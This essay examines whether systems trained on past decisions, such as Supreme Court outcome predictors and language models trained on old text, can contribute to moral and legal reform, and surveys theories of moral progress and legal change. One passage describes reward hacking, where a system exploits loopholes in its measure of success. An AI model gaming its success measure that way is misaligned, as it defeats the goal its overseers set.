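# Can systems trained on past practice produce moral and legal reform?

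## What trained systems learn from past decisions

Moral and legal reform is the deliberate change of an accepted norm because people judge it wrong or inadequate, as in the abolition of slavery and the end of legal racial segregation. Machine-learning systems, including the language models behind chatbots and the statistical models that forecast court rulings, get their abilities largely from past practice, meaning the record of what people have decided, written and preferred. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems can contribute to reform or can only repeat the norms in that record. The answer depends partly on what a system learns from the record, which varies by training method.

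In 1953 many American states ran racially segregated schools, relying on the "separate but equal" doctrine, which the Supreme Court had approved in 1896. In May 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court held that segregated public schools violate the Constitution. In *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman trained a model on the Court's decisions from 1946 to 1953, then forecast every later case up to 2013 using only information available before each decision.

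Suppose someone had used such a model to predict *Brown*. Its output is either "affirm" or "reverse", meaning that the Supreme Court upholds or overturns the lower court's judgment. The lower court in Kansas had ruled against the black families, so the correct forecast was "reverse". The Court reverses most of the cases it agrees to hear (5,077 of the 7,700 in the study). A model that had learned only this pattern would have predicted *Brown* correctly, and none of its variables would have measured whether segregation is unjust.

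### Predicting a reform, arguing for it and bringing it about

In 1953, someone forecasting the outcome of Brown v. Board of Education needed to predict only how nine judges would vote. Thurgood Marshall, who argued for the families, had to give the judges reasons, and only the judges could change the law. A trained system might attempt to predict, argue or decide a case, but success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

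Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that a lawyer's goal, persuading the judge, is fairly measurable. But a judge in a common-law country, where earlier decisions bind later courts, also makes law for future cases, and people disagree about what makes a law good.

*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) models the power to change the law mathematically. It treats precedent as a set of past cases, each labeled with its outcome. In the model, a high court with a new view of the law overturns precedent by deleting some of the cases whose labels conflict with that view, but only as many as necessary for a single consistent rule to fit the rest. A predictor takes the set of cases as given and, however accurate its forecasts, does not change it as an overruling court does.

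Forecasts can still affect reform indirectly. Law firms already use outcome prediction to advise clients on their risks, and a client who learns that a challenge will probably fail may never bring it.

### What each training method rewards

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers. For court cases, the examples are descriptions of past disputes (the parties, the legal issue, the lower court), and the answers are the outcomes. The algorithm searches for a function that maps descriptions to outcomes, and success means accuracy on cases it has not yet processed. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes from 1816 to 2015, a score that does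 not measure whether the Court decided well.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) at each point in a large body of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This lowers the model's surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of that probability. Surprise is one bit for a word given a probability of one half and three bits for a word given one eighth.

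A current chatbot is poorly suited to simulating 1953, because its training text includes decades of commentary on *Brown*. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a chatbot to play a character from an earlier date does not reliably remove this later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models on old text alone. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, then measured its surprisal (how improbable it rates a text) for 2,344 historical events. Surprisal began to rise for events around the cutoff date and stayed higher for later ones, while a modern model's surprisal was roughly flat across the centuries.

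*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar rise in surprise for talkie, a larger model trained on books, newspapers and case law from before 1931. The rise was sharpest for events of the 1950s and 1960s, which were decades of civil-rights reform. However, the events came from a newspaper's general "On This Day" feature, so the result cannot separate surprise at moral change from surprise at everything else.

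Such models also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, one model continued with a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This was a single sample, and the prompt named the topic; a neutral opening produced a birth notice. The paper treats the reproduction of prejudice as evidence that training worked, which is correct by the standard of pretraining. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. These results don't establish what people of the period believed in general, since a corpus contains only writing that was printed and preserved.

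Preference training usually comes after pretraining. Human raters, or a model standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. The training succeeds when the model's answers match the rater's preferences, whatever the reasons for them. Those preferences can differ greatly from the text the model first learned from, as they did with talkie. Levine and colleagues first tuned the model on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, then used a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the rater. Talkie's average mark for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five, but a smaller version also picked up the modern habit of writing in listicles. A developer can thus move a model away from its training text by choosing a different rater, though the past shaped the rater's preferences too.

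Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that explains the choices people made and, ideally, predicts their choices in new situations. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the result depends heavily on what the designer assumes about human error. For example, a record of judges refusing a class of claims does not settle which assumption about the judges is right. If the designer assumes that they always pursue their goals competently, the refusals imply that they wanted to refuse those claims. If the designer allows for prejudice or haste, the same refusals may count as lapses from a goal of equal treatment that the judges served elsewhere.

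Reinforcement learning doesn't need a record of correct answers when results can be checked. The system attempts a task many times, an automatic test passes or fails each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method works well for computer programs and formal proofs, and it can find solutions that nobody has written down. Past text still influences a language model trained this way, because pretraining shapes which attempts the model makes.

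The obstacle in morals and law is how to measure success. Valvoda and colleagues argue that any metric for morally acceptable law is contestable. A developer could use a measurable standard instead, such as persuading judges, but this would reward whatever today's judges find persuasive. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes the related problem of reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its measure of success and misses the goal behind it.

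### One hundred similar cases

Suppose a court has heard 100 similar claims, refused 90 and granted 10, and nothing in the files separates the winners from the losers. For a new claim of the same kind, a well-calibrated predictor, meaning one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, gives 90% for refusal and 10% for a grant. These probabilities minimize average surprise, at about 0.47 bits per case. A predictor that put refusal at 99% would average about 0.68 bits, because each of the ten grants would be much more surprising at a probability of 1%.

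These probabilities are not yet a decision. Somebody has to add a rule that turns them into one.

A system that always picks the likelier outcome refuses all of the next hundred claims. If those refusals enter the record for the next round of training, the ten grants become an even smaller share of it. A system can instead sample, drawing each outcome at random in proportion to its probability. It then refuses about 90 of the next hundred claims and grants about 10, so the minority view continues to appear in its decisions. But if the court goes on as before, always refusing agrees with it 90% of the time and sampling only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a developer who scores systems by accuracy will choose the one that never grants a claim.

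Chatbots often sample, but a setting called temperature can first shift probability toward the likelier outcomes. At a temperature of 0.5, the 10% chance of a grant would shrink to about 1%.

A system can learn from past decisions without always following the majority of them, so an objection to majority decision does not automatically count against learning. Sampling from past decisions is not reform either, because some claimants would win by chance, with no reason to distinguish them from those who lose. Such a method violates the principle that courts should treat like cases alike.

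The order of the cases matters too. If the ten grants are the ten most recent decisions, the court has probably changed its mind, and 90% is a bad forecast. Between 1816 and 2015, the Supreme Court affirmed 16,718 judgments and reversed 11,291, but it reversed in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms. Katz and colleagues tested a rule that always predicts the most common outcome among all earlier decisions. The rule still predicts "affirm" for the modern Court, and would switch only after several decades of unanimous reversals. A version that counts only the previous decade got 67.5% of outcomes right over the two centuries. These figures show that what a system learns from the record depends on how much of the record its designer includes. They are only weak evidence about reform, because reversing a lower court is not the same as overruling a precedent.

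Real systems may also fail to learn the 90 and the 10 properly, because outcome datasets usually record a six-to-one ruling and a unanimous one in the same way. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes in about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges split on roughly 7% of the questions, most often with a single dissenter.

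The study separates two meanings of calibration. A model may be calibrated to its own accuracy, so that it is right nine times in ten when it gives 90%, or to human votes, so that it is unsure where judges disagree. The study measured the second kind by the distance between the model's probabilities and the judges' actual vote shares, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. The average distance was 0.25 on unanimous questions and 0.41 on split ones, and training directly on the vote shares lowered the figure for split questions by less than 0.01. Training on outcomes evidently does not guarantee calibration to human disagreement, but the test set had only 112 split votes and the model was small even for 2024, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

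### Change, reform, progress and dissatisfaction

A system that follows a shift in the record has detected change, meaning any difference in practice over time, but not necessarily reform. Reform happens when someone judges an accepted norm to be wrong or inadequate and deliberately alters it. The Supreme Court, for example, decided about 150 cases a term between 1950 and 1990 and fewer than 90 afterwards, which could have happened without anyone thinking the old number was wrong.

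Moral progress also requires that the change be an improvement. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. Both were reforms, but people who count one as progress usually count the other as a step back. General impressions of the past do not settle such questions. Earlier studies found that people tend to see past societies as more moral than their own, although in surveys repeated over many years, ratings of contemporary morality stayed fairly stable. Yakura and colleagues built on these findings with an experiment in which 240 participants tried to predict the moral verdicts of either talkie or a modern model. The talkie group came away with a less favorable view of the past. A frequency count can show that grants have replaced refusals, but someone still has to supply a standard for judging whether that is an improvement.

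Reform starts with dissatisfaction, which combines the judgment that an accepted norm is wrong with the motive to change it. People often have one without the other. A judge may think a statute unjust and still apply it for thirty years out of duty to the legislature. A lawyer may work hard to overturn a rule she has no objection to because a client is paying her. As Valvoda and colleagues note, advocates need not believe that their own arguments are morally sound.

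The separation matters more for trained systems. Heylighen accepts that language models can imitate human value judgments very accurately, but argues that they have only "acquired preferences", with goals that come from users' requests and no drive of their own. This theoretical argument draws on the biology of living organisms and mainly concerns motive. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, cautions that people do not create their norms from nothing either, but rework the norms they inherit, as learning machines do. Delacroix attributes the difference between people and these machines to habit and the shock people feel when it is disturbed.

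Someone who denies that a trained system can be dissatisfied may be denying that it can judge a rule unjust, that it can be motivated to change the rule, or both. Asking a model whether an accepted rule is unjust, and examining its reasons, tests its judgment but not its motivation, since a model may condemn a rule whenever a user asks and otherwise do nothing about it.

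## How moral practice changes

Philosophers who study moral progress disagree about why people become dissatisfied with a norm they once accepted. Many test their theories on the abolition of slavery, because almost everyone now considers it an improvement and historians have studied the campaigns closely. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", shows why the case is hard to explain. He commanded slave ships, so he knew what happened on them. He was also deeply religious at the time, yet according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had no moral scruples about the trade. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

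Objections to slavery were much older than the organized movement against it. According to the Open University, Jean Bodin called for abolition in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira did so in the 1650s, but moral philosophers mostly took slavery for granted. An organized critique began in the eighteenth century with John Woolman and his fellow Quakers. In the late 1780s, campaigners set out to persuade the British authorities to end the slave trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Within a few years, according to HistPhil (2023), local societies had flooded Parliament with petitions and many households were boycotting slave-grown sugar. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution then stalled the campaign for a time.

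Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Some people wanted only the first reform for the time being. Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* reports that William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign, wrote in 1807 that slavery ought to continue for a while because the slaves were not yet capable of enjoying freedom. The 1833 act paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people it freed, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

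An older explanation of British abolition gave moral change only a minor part. The historian Eric Williams argued that the slave economy was already failing, so Britain gave up something that was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher, who called abolition "econocide", and other historians have since argued that the slave economy was thriving and that abolition cost Britain a great deal. If they are right, self-interest does not explain the reform, and a theory of moral change has to explain why so many people supported it.

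### Reasoning from ideas people already hold

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) argues that moral beliefs progress when people more deeply understand concepts they already have, and that moral practices progress when people build this understanding into behavior and institutions. On this view, a reformer could not make a wholly new moral concept intelligible to the people she wanted to persuade. Eighteenth-century Britons already prized liberty and condemned cruelty, so abolitionists could argue that anyone who understood these ideas properly would see that they ruled out slavery. Dissatisfaction begins when someone who accepts a concept, who may even be a slave owner, notices that a practice falls short of it. Immanent criticism also starts from such failures, since it judges a practice by standards its participants already profess.

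The order of events poses a problem for this account. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes the idea that people first gain an insight and then change their practices. *Moral progress*, a survey of the field by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), cites an argument that people often adopt progressive values only after a change is under way. Newton fits that pattern, but Woolman condemned slavery while the law and most of his neighbors still accepted it. Insight may come first for a few pioneers and late for most other people, in which case Moody-Adams better explains how a reform starts than how it spreads.

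Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He starts from humans' evolved concern for relatives and fellow group members. Someone who defends her conduct to her group must give reasons the others can accept, and "it benefits me" is not such a reason. She therefore comes to give her own interests no more weight than those of other members. But the same reasoning gives her no grounds for stopping at the edge of the group, because an outsider can point out that "it benefits us" is no better. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

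According to Sauer and colleagues, Western societies widened their concern from families and tribes to nations and eventually to all of humanity, and Singer argues that they should go on to include most animals and future generations. In Singer's account, dissatisfaction comes from noticing an arbitrary boundary, which a person can do without having suffered from it. His account therefore most readily allows for reform by a system that can reason but has no stake in the outcome.

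The history of abolition offers some support, because campaigners did demand consistency. But consistency could not settle the matter while many defenders of slavery denied that Africans were rational enough to have natural rights. Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* describes how abolitionists responded by organizing speaking tours and funding publications in which freed Africans demonstrated their rationality. The inference from equal rationality to equal rights was useful only once audiences had this evidence.

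Even someone who accepts the premises may stop reasoning early. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet in a podcast interview, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018). Condorcet held that slavery grievously violated enslaved people's rights, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most people then being born into slavery enslaved for decades. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately, because a violation of rights should not continue. Anderson concludes that his reasoning about slavery was biased. A defender of Singer could answer that Condorcet reasoned too little, since simply comparing his two positions exposes the inconsistency. That answer keeps Singer's account logically intact but makes it less convincing as history, because Condorcet was an unusually able reasoner and still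 did not make the comparison.

Other philosophers think moral practice changes mainly through feeling. Their account, a rival to that of *The Expanding Circle*, belongs to the tradition of David Hume, which Annette Baier and Richard Rorty continued. It holds that people come to sympathize with strangers by learning to imagine their lives. *Is There Progress in Morality?* judges this account more plausible than the rationalist one. Iris Murdoch held a related view, that moral change begins with seeing other people more justly. Abolitionists evidently put some trust in sympathy. According to Buchanan and Powell, they sent artists onto slave ships under false pretenses to draw the conditions below deck, then distributed copies of the drawings widely.

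### Problems, crises and favorable conditions

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought philosophers should stop looking for principles that hold in every possible world. In Anderson's account of his method, people start with the principles they have, find out what happens when they live by them, and ask whether the results satisfy everyone concerned. They also examine the biases of whoever is asking. Dissatisfaction comes from experience, when a norm causes trouble for those who live under it.

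Philip Kitcher develops this approach in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Early human groups depended on cooperation, but their members' concern for one another was limited and often failed. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. The groups worked out norms to remedy them, partly through discussion "around the campfire", and Kitcher counts a change as progress when the new norms remedy these failures better. Slavery is an altruism failure on a vast scale. Kitcher also argues that great inequality cannot last today, because the poor and oppressed have ever better means of violent retaliation.

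Buchanan and Powell take Kitcher to mean that progress solves such problems to the benefit of both sides, and they raise two objections. First, many societies now go to real expense to protect those who can neither contribute much to cooperation nor threaten it, such as animals and severely disabled people. Kitcher replies that domestication has brought animals into an enlarged cooperative society, but this doesn't obviously cover wild animals. Second, the harms of an unjust arrangement fall mostly on its victims. West Indian planters made money for generations while the people they enslaved suffered, so the planters had little reason to solve the problem. An account based on problem-solving needs to explain how a problem for one group becomes a problem for another.

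Rahel Jaeggi explains moral change through crises. In *Critique of Forms of Life* (published in German in 2014), she treats a form of life, such as the family or a system of labor, as a set of practices people developed to deal with problems. A crisis occurs when these practices no longer deal with the problems, or when they fail to meet the norms that participants themselves associate with those practices. A crisis can exist before anyone involved describes it as one. People learn from it if they understand why the old arrangement failed and change it accordingly, and they regress if they block this understanding. Applied to slavery, Jaeggi's account would emphasize the conflict between forced labor and the ideal of free labor that the same societies increasingly professed.

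The evidence for such an account is a historical narrative in which each stage responds to the failure of the one before. But a historian can describe almost any lasting change as learning. To guard against this, she would have to show that people at the time understood the failure and acted on that understanding. She may find evidence of this in letters and debates.

Buchanan and Powell ask instead what conditions make people willing to include outsiders. They compare human beings to water fleas, some of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. This armor protects a flea but slows it down, so growing it is only worthwhile when there is danger. They propose that people likewise develop hostile attitudes to outsiders when they grow up among signs of threat, such as infectious disease, scarce resources or attacks by other groups. Where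 these signs are weak, more inclusive attitudes can develop, though this is not guaranteed.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it becomes widespread and stable only in secure and fairly prosperous societies. They add that people may lose it if harsh conditions return, or if they wrongly believe such conditions exist. Powerful people sometimes have an interest in spreading that belief. For example, opponents of emancipation predicted that freed slaves would attack their former masters and that the economy would collapse. Buchanan and Powell suggest these predictions may have mattered as much as open racism did.

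Buchanan and Powell draw some of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. The stranger decides in advance which offers to accept, and if he rejects the actual offer, both get nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Buchanan and Powell take this as a sign that attitudes to outsiders depend on circumstances. The experiment supports that modest claim, but the slave trade was a developed market too, and its merchants dealt fairly with distant partners while selling human beings.

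Buchanan and Powell argue that abolition in Britain required growing wealth and physical security, unprecedented literacy, a free press and a government that responded to public opinion. They do not claim that these conditions were enough, and Britain was in fact the leading slave-trading nation for much of the eighteenth century, while its wealth was growing. Something more specific also had to happen, and Brown stresses how unlikely it was. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organization, he argues that critics had questioned slavery in many civilizations but that lasting, successful advocacy against it began only once. Because every later abolition happened in a world where the British movement had existed, researchers have no independent second case on which to test their theories.

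Buchanan and Powell argue that people's dissatisfaction in these favorable conditions comes from a general human capacity to reflect on norms and revise them, even to their own disadvantage. They infer the capacity from its results, such as abolition and laws against cruelty to animals. Everyone may have it, but a frightened or hungry person has less chance to use it.

### Resistance and honor

Anderson doubts that reflection will lead the powerful to reform, however secure they are. Powerful people make the rules, seldom suffer from them and rarely hear criticism that they can't ignore. She finds that slaveholders filled volumes arguing that their slaves were content and better off than factory workers in the North, whose employers dismissed them in a recession. A debater could go on answering such arguments indefinitely. Anderson replies that slaves continuously escaped to the North, while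 no such stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement.

Anderson holds that moral principles are principles people can will together, so a large group's refusal of a rule is direct evidence against it. She calls the expression of this refusal "contention", which includes complaints, petitions, and conduct that stops a rule from operating normally. Slaves, for example, left plantations without a pass, broke tools, or killed and ate their owners' pigs. At Christmas in 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved workers in Jamaica, led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, stopped work, and the authorities executed several hundred people under martial law. Parliament voted to abolish slavery less than two years later. On her account, the people who suffer a wrong are dissatisfied first, and they make other people dissatisfied by disrupting those people's lives.

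Disputes continued after emancipation because nobody had settled what free labor would involve. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living, or trials of new moral rules under real conditions. In all three, freed people contested the terms of their work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists, arguing in the abstract, would have given them. If Anderson is right, the abolitionists' arguments did not fully describe the reform, and the freed people who had to live with the result supplied the rest.

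Two facts suggest that contention is only part of the explanation. Enslaved people had revolted in many earlier societies without bringing about abolition, so their resistance was not enough without allies, printing presses or a legislature that could respond. Some reforms also help those who cannot organize at all. Buchanan and Powell find the improving treatment of animals especially encouraging because the pressure came entirely from outside the mistreated group. Contention may still be necessary where the victims can speak, since others are likely to misjudge what they want.

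To explain why the allies acted, Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* that reformers ended practices such as slavery by mobilizing a sense of collective honor and shame. In a passage from his book quoted in The New York Times (2010), he denies that new moral arguments won people over, because slavery was "always an assault on the humanity of the slave". People in Britain had already heard the case against it. For Big Think, he defines honor as an entitlement to respect under some code. A person can be ashamed of what her country does even if she is neither its victim nor its agent, and the shame gives her a motive that the moral judgment alone did not.

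Appiah's account also explains why British workers supported abolition even though many of them held racist views. According to a summary in International Socialism, he argues that their own fight for recognition depended on the dignity of labor, which slavery insulted. They could therefore want to end slavery for the sake of their own standing, which makes this a clear example of motive being separate from judgment.

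Appiah's evidence is again a small set of cases, chiefly dueling, Chinese footbinding and slavery. A specialist in slavery, writing in *The New York Review of Books*, valued his work on national honor but was not persuaded that honor is the only way to remove social ills. A critic in *International Socialism* objects that he names none of the Chinese women who campaigned against footbinding, which makes the reform look like a gift from educated men. Honor can also protect a bad norm, as it protected dueling for centuries. It makes people care about living up to a code, so it supports reform only after someone has changed the code.

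### Wrongs without a name

All these accounts are easier to apply when people can describe what is wrong. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker discusses a case in which they could not. In the early 1970s Carmita Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University, where a senior professor repeatedly touched her against her will. The strain made her ill, and she left after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had made her leave, so she gave "personal reasons", and the office rejected her claim.

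Wood then talked to other women, and they found that most of them had similar stories. In 1975 a group of them planned a public meeting and, needing a name for its subject, considered phrases such as "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before choosing "sexual harassment". Fricker calls the earlier situation hermeneutical injustice. This occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience because their society lacks a shared concept for it, a gap that exists because people like them have had too little part in shaping those concepts. Sauer and colleagues count the new concept as a form of moral progress in itself, because it let people understand an injustice and explain it to others.

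A missing concept differs from a concept that people have but do not use. In a text from Ohio State University (2026), the philosopher Briana Toole discusses the riddle of a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, although the boy's father is elsewhere. Many listeners can't solve it because they don't imagine that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In Russia, where about 70% of doctors are women, it is no riddle. Listeners who can't solve it have the concept of a female surgeon and only need a reminder. Wood's listeners at the benefits office lacked the concept they needed, and nobody could yet have reminded them of it.

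The case counts against a strict version of Moody-Adams's view, because the women did more than understand an old concept better. But it is consistent with a milder version. The women built the new term from familiar words and could explain it through familiar ideas of coercion and unfair treatment, which is why other people understood it so quickly.

Wood's case also shows how a record can mislead a system trained on it. The reason for leaving recorded in her file concealed the wrong done to her, and a model trained on thousands of such files would learn that women often leave work for personal reasons. A language model trained on everything printed before 1975 would have had both "sexual" and "harassment" in its training data and might have put them together. But it would have had no reason to favor that combination over countless others, because the experiences it unites were mostly unwritten.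 If the women had written down their stories, a system might have grouped them by similarity before the pattern had a name. Someone would still have had to recognize the pattern as a wrong, which the women did partly through their relief at finding that they were not alone.

### Whether later means better

So far "progress" has meant changes that most readers approve of. Sauer and colleagues distinguish a broad conception, which counts any morally desirable change, from narrower ones. Buchanan and Powell's narrow conception counts only improvements that come at least partly from people using or improving their moral capacities. Murder became much rarer in Europe after about 1450, mainly because states got better at keeping the peace, so this is progress only in the broad sense. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) mentions falling absolute poverty and child mortality as further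 candidates, but says much work remains before anyone can claim moral progress on that basis. If Williams had been right that Britain ended slavery because it was no longer profitable, abolition would also have been progress mostly in the broad sense.

Philosophers disagree about the standard too. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, consider possible measures including total happiness and the share of actions people perform out of respect for others. Martha Nussbaum uses a list of ten capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment. Many researchers avoid the choice by starting from changes that most people already call progress. Critics reply that this method takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce it.

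Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, so abolitionists got something right in roughly the way a scientist does. Michael Huemer, as Sauer and colleagues present him, argues that realism best explains why so many societies have recently moved in the same liberal direction, away from slavery, torture and conquest. In his view, the least biased people tend to be influential, because intelligence contributes to both low bias and prestige, so their judgments spread. Other realists argue that injustice itself causes instability, which helps explain why unjust institutions fall.

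Huemer's critics Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster explain the same trend without moral truths. They argue that liberal norms attract people because they offer safety, and that liberal societies cooperate better and grow richer. The history of abolition is another difficulty for Huemer. Agreement among many countries that slavery is wrong would be strong evidence of a moral truth if each had reached it separately, but the movement began once and then spread, and the British navy spent decades suppressing the slave trade by force. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the belief is true, though it does not show that it is false.

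Constructivists and pragmatists judge moral improvement without appealing to facts beyond human practice. For Anderson, a norm is better if everyone who lives under it could accept it, and for Kitcher, if it does more to remedy altruism failures. Jaeggi judges a change by the quality of the learning that produced it. The difficulty for these views is deciding whose perspectives count. A planter in 1780 might have said that Jamaican society accepted slavery, which was plausible only if he left out most of the people in Jamaica. Anderson's standard doesn't allow him to leave them out, because it covers everyone bound by a rule, but he could ask why he should adopt that standard. A realist would answer that it is correct, while a pragmatist has to argue that people tend to make fewer mistakes when their inquiries include everyone's views.

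Sceptics about moral progress think that later generations see progress only because they approve of their own values. Musschenga and Meynen remark that most Dutch people today would say their country has progressed morally since the sixteenth century, but that Dutch people of the sixteenth century might well disagree. *Whither Moral Progress?* illustrates the problem with a random walk, a series of steps in random directions. Anyone who judges past values by their distance from present ones will see steady progress, even if values changed at random.

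Random changes in norms can look like moral progress when people judge the past by their own norms. Suppose a society has many yes-or-no norms, and each has a 10% chance of reversing in every generation. The share of norms on which people *t* generations ago agreed with people today is, on average, (1 + 0.8^*t*)/2. That gives 55% ten generations back, 66% five generations back and 90% one generation back. Agreement rises toward the present even though every change is random, and people living ten generations later would see the same rise toward their own norms.

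The argument shows that agreement with the present is not evidence of progress, but it does not show that moral history is a random walk. If it were, countries would have readopted slavery about as often as they abolished it, and they have not. People can also imagine descendants who are morally better than they are, which would make no sense if "better" meant only "more like us". Past generations were confidently wrong about slavery, so the present one is probably wrong about something too, which is more troubling for believers in progress than the argument is.

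The accounts disagree most about whether reform depends on things people can write down. The last column of the table lists what a system trained on written records could take from each account.

| Account | Who becomes dissatisfied | What reform mainly requires | What written records could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody-Adams | Anyone who sees a practice fall short of an accepted concept | Inference | The concepts and many arguments about applying them |
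| Singer | Anyone who notices an arbitrary boundary | Inference, with information about those outside it | Most of the premises, and examples of the reasoning |
| Dewey and Kitcher | People who live with a norm's bad effects | Experience and information | Results of norms already tried, but not of new ones |
| Jaeggi | Participants in a practice that is failing | Experience of a crisis | Signs of the crisis and earlier attempts to solve it |
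| Buchanan and Powell | People secure enough to reconsider their norms | Security, information and inference | Evidence on whether a feared threat is real, but not security itself |
| Anderson | The wronged first, then those whose lives they disrupt | Conflict and experience | Testimony and traces of resistance, but not pressure |
| Appiah | Members of a group who feel ashamed of it | Social standing | The honor code and past appeals to it, but no standing under it |
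| Fricker | People whose experience has no name | Shared experience and a new concept | Scattered accounts, if anyone wrote them down |

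## How law changes

Moral norms can change without anyone having the authority to change them. Carmita Wood and the women around her didn't need permission to start talking about sexual harassment, but only a court or a legislature could make it unlawful. Legal systems have rules about who may change the law and how, and these rules limit how far each person can break with the past.

### The means of legal change

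The smallest change is distinguishing, in which a court declines to apply a precedent because the new case differs from it in a legally relevant way. Even the lowest court may do this, and many small distinctions can leave a rule with little effect. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, Benjamin Cardozo (1921), then a judge on New York's highest court, gives the example of the rule that only the people who made a contract could sue on it. New York's courts first let outsiders sue in exceptional cases if the contract was made for their benefit, then treated more and more cases as exceptional until little of the rule was left. English courts kept the rule, and Parliament changed it in 1999.

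A court overrules a precedent by declaring that it is no longer law. It can overrule its own decisions or those of lower courts, but a trial judge who thinks a Supreme Court precedent is unjust still has to follow it. Some courts have treated their own past decisions as binding, as the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did until 1966.

Overruling can surprise even the people closest to a case. Cardozo describes a man who was hurt in a defective car and won at trial against the manufacturer. A federal appeals court reversed the verdict because he was not the car's original buyer. At the second trial, the judge followed that ruling and dismissed the claim. By then New York's highest court had held, in a different case, that manufacturers do owe a duty to people in his position, so the appeals court changed its mind and reversed the dismissal. Its earlier ruling in the same dispute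 had been the best available evidence of how it would rule, but a prediction based on that ruling would have been wrong.

Cardozo thought judges should abandon a rule more readily when experience has shown it to be unjust or harmful, and when the people in the dispute probably did not rely on it. Reliance matters because a court usually applies its new rule to past events.

Judges can also give an old text a new meaning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination because of sex but does not mention sexual harassment, which had no accepted name at the time. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the ban covers it. Any court that applies a text may reinterpret it, though a higher court can reverse its decision. Textualists object that judges who give a text a new meaning are rewriting the law.

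An outvoted judge can write a dissent, which has no legal force unless a later majority adopts its reasoning. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed states to criminalize sex between people of the same sex. When the Court overruled *Bowers* in 2003, the majority wrote that Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent should have controlled the earlier case.

Legislatures have the most freedom, since they can replace a rule without showing that it conflicts with earlier law. Oliver Wendell Holmes illustrated the difference with theft in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*. Early English law punished only people who wrongfully took property from someone else's possession. Judges stretched the crime to cover people who got possession by a trick, but dropping the requirement of a wrongful taking "would have seemed too bold", so legislators had to make embezzlement a crime. The US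 Constitution limits what a legislature can do, but it can also be amended, through a harder procedure. One amendment undid *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 ruling that black Americans could not be citizens.

These ways of changing the law leave different traces in a record of decisions. When courts distinguish a rule away, exceptions accumulate, and a trained system could detect the trend. A statute may change every later outcome at once, and the earlier cases may contain no sign that the change was coming.

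### Law as prediction

In the same lecture, Holmes proposed looking at law as a bad man would, someone who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of jail. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do to him, not whether a rule follows from principles of justice. Holmes concluded that by law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing more. On this view, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that anyone who breaks it will have to pay damages.

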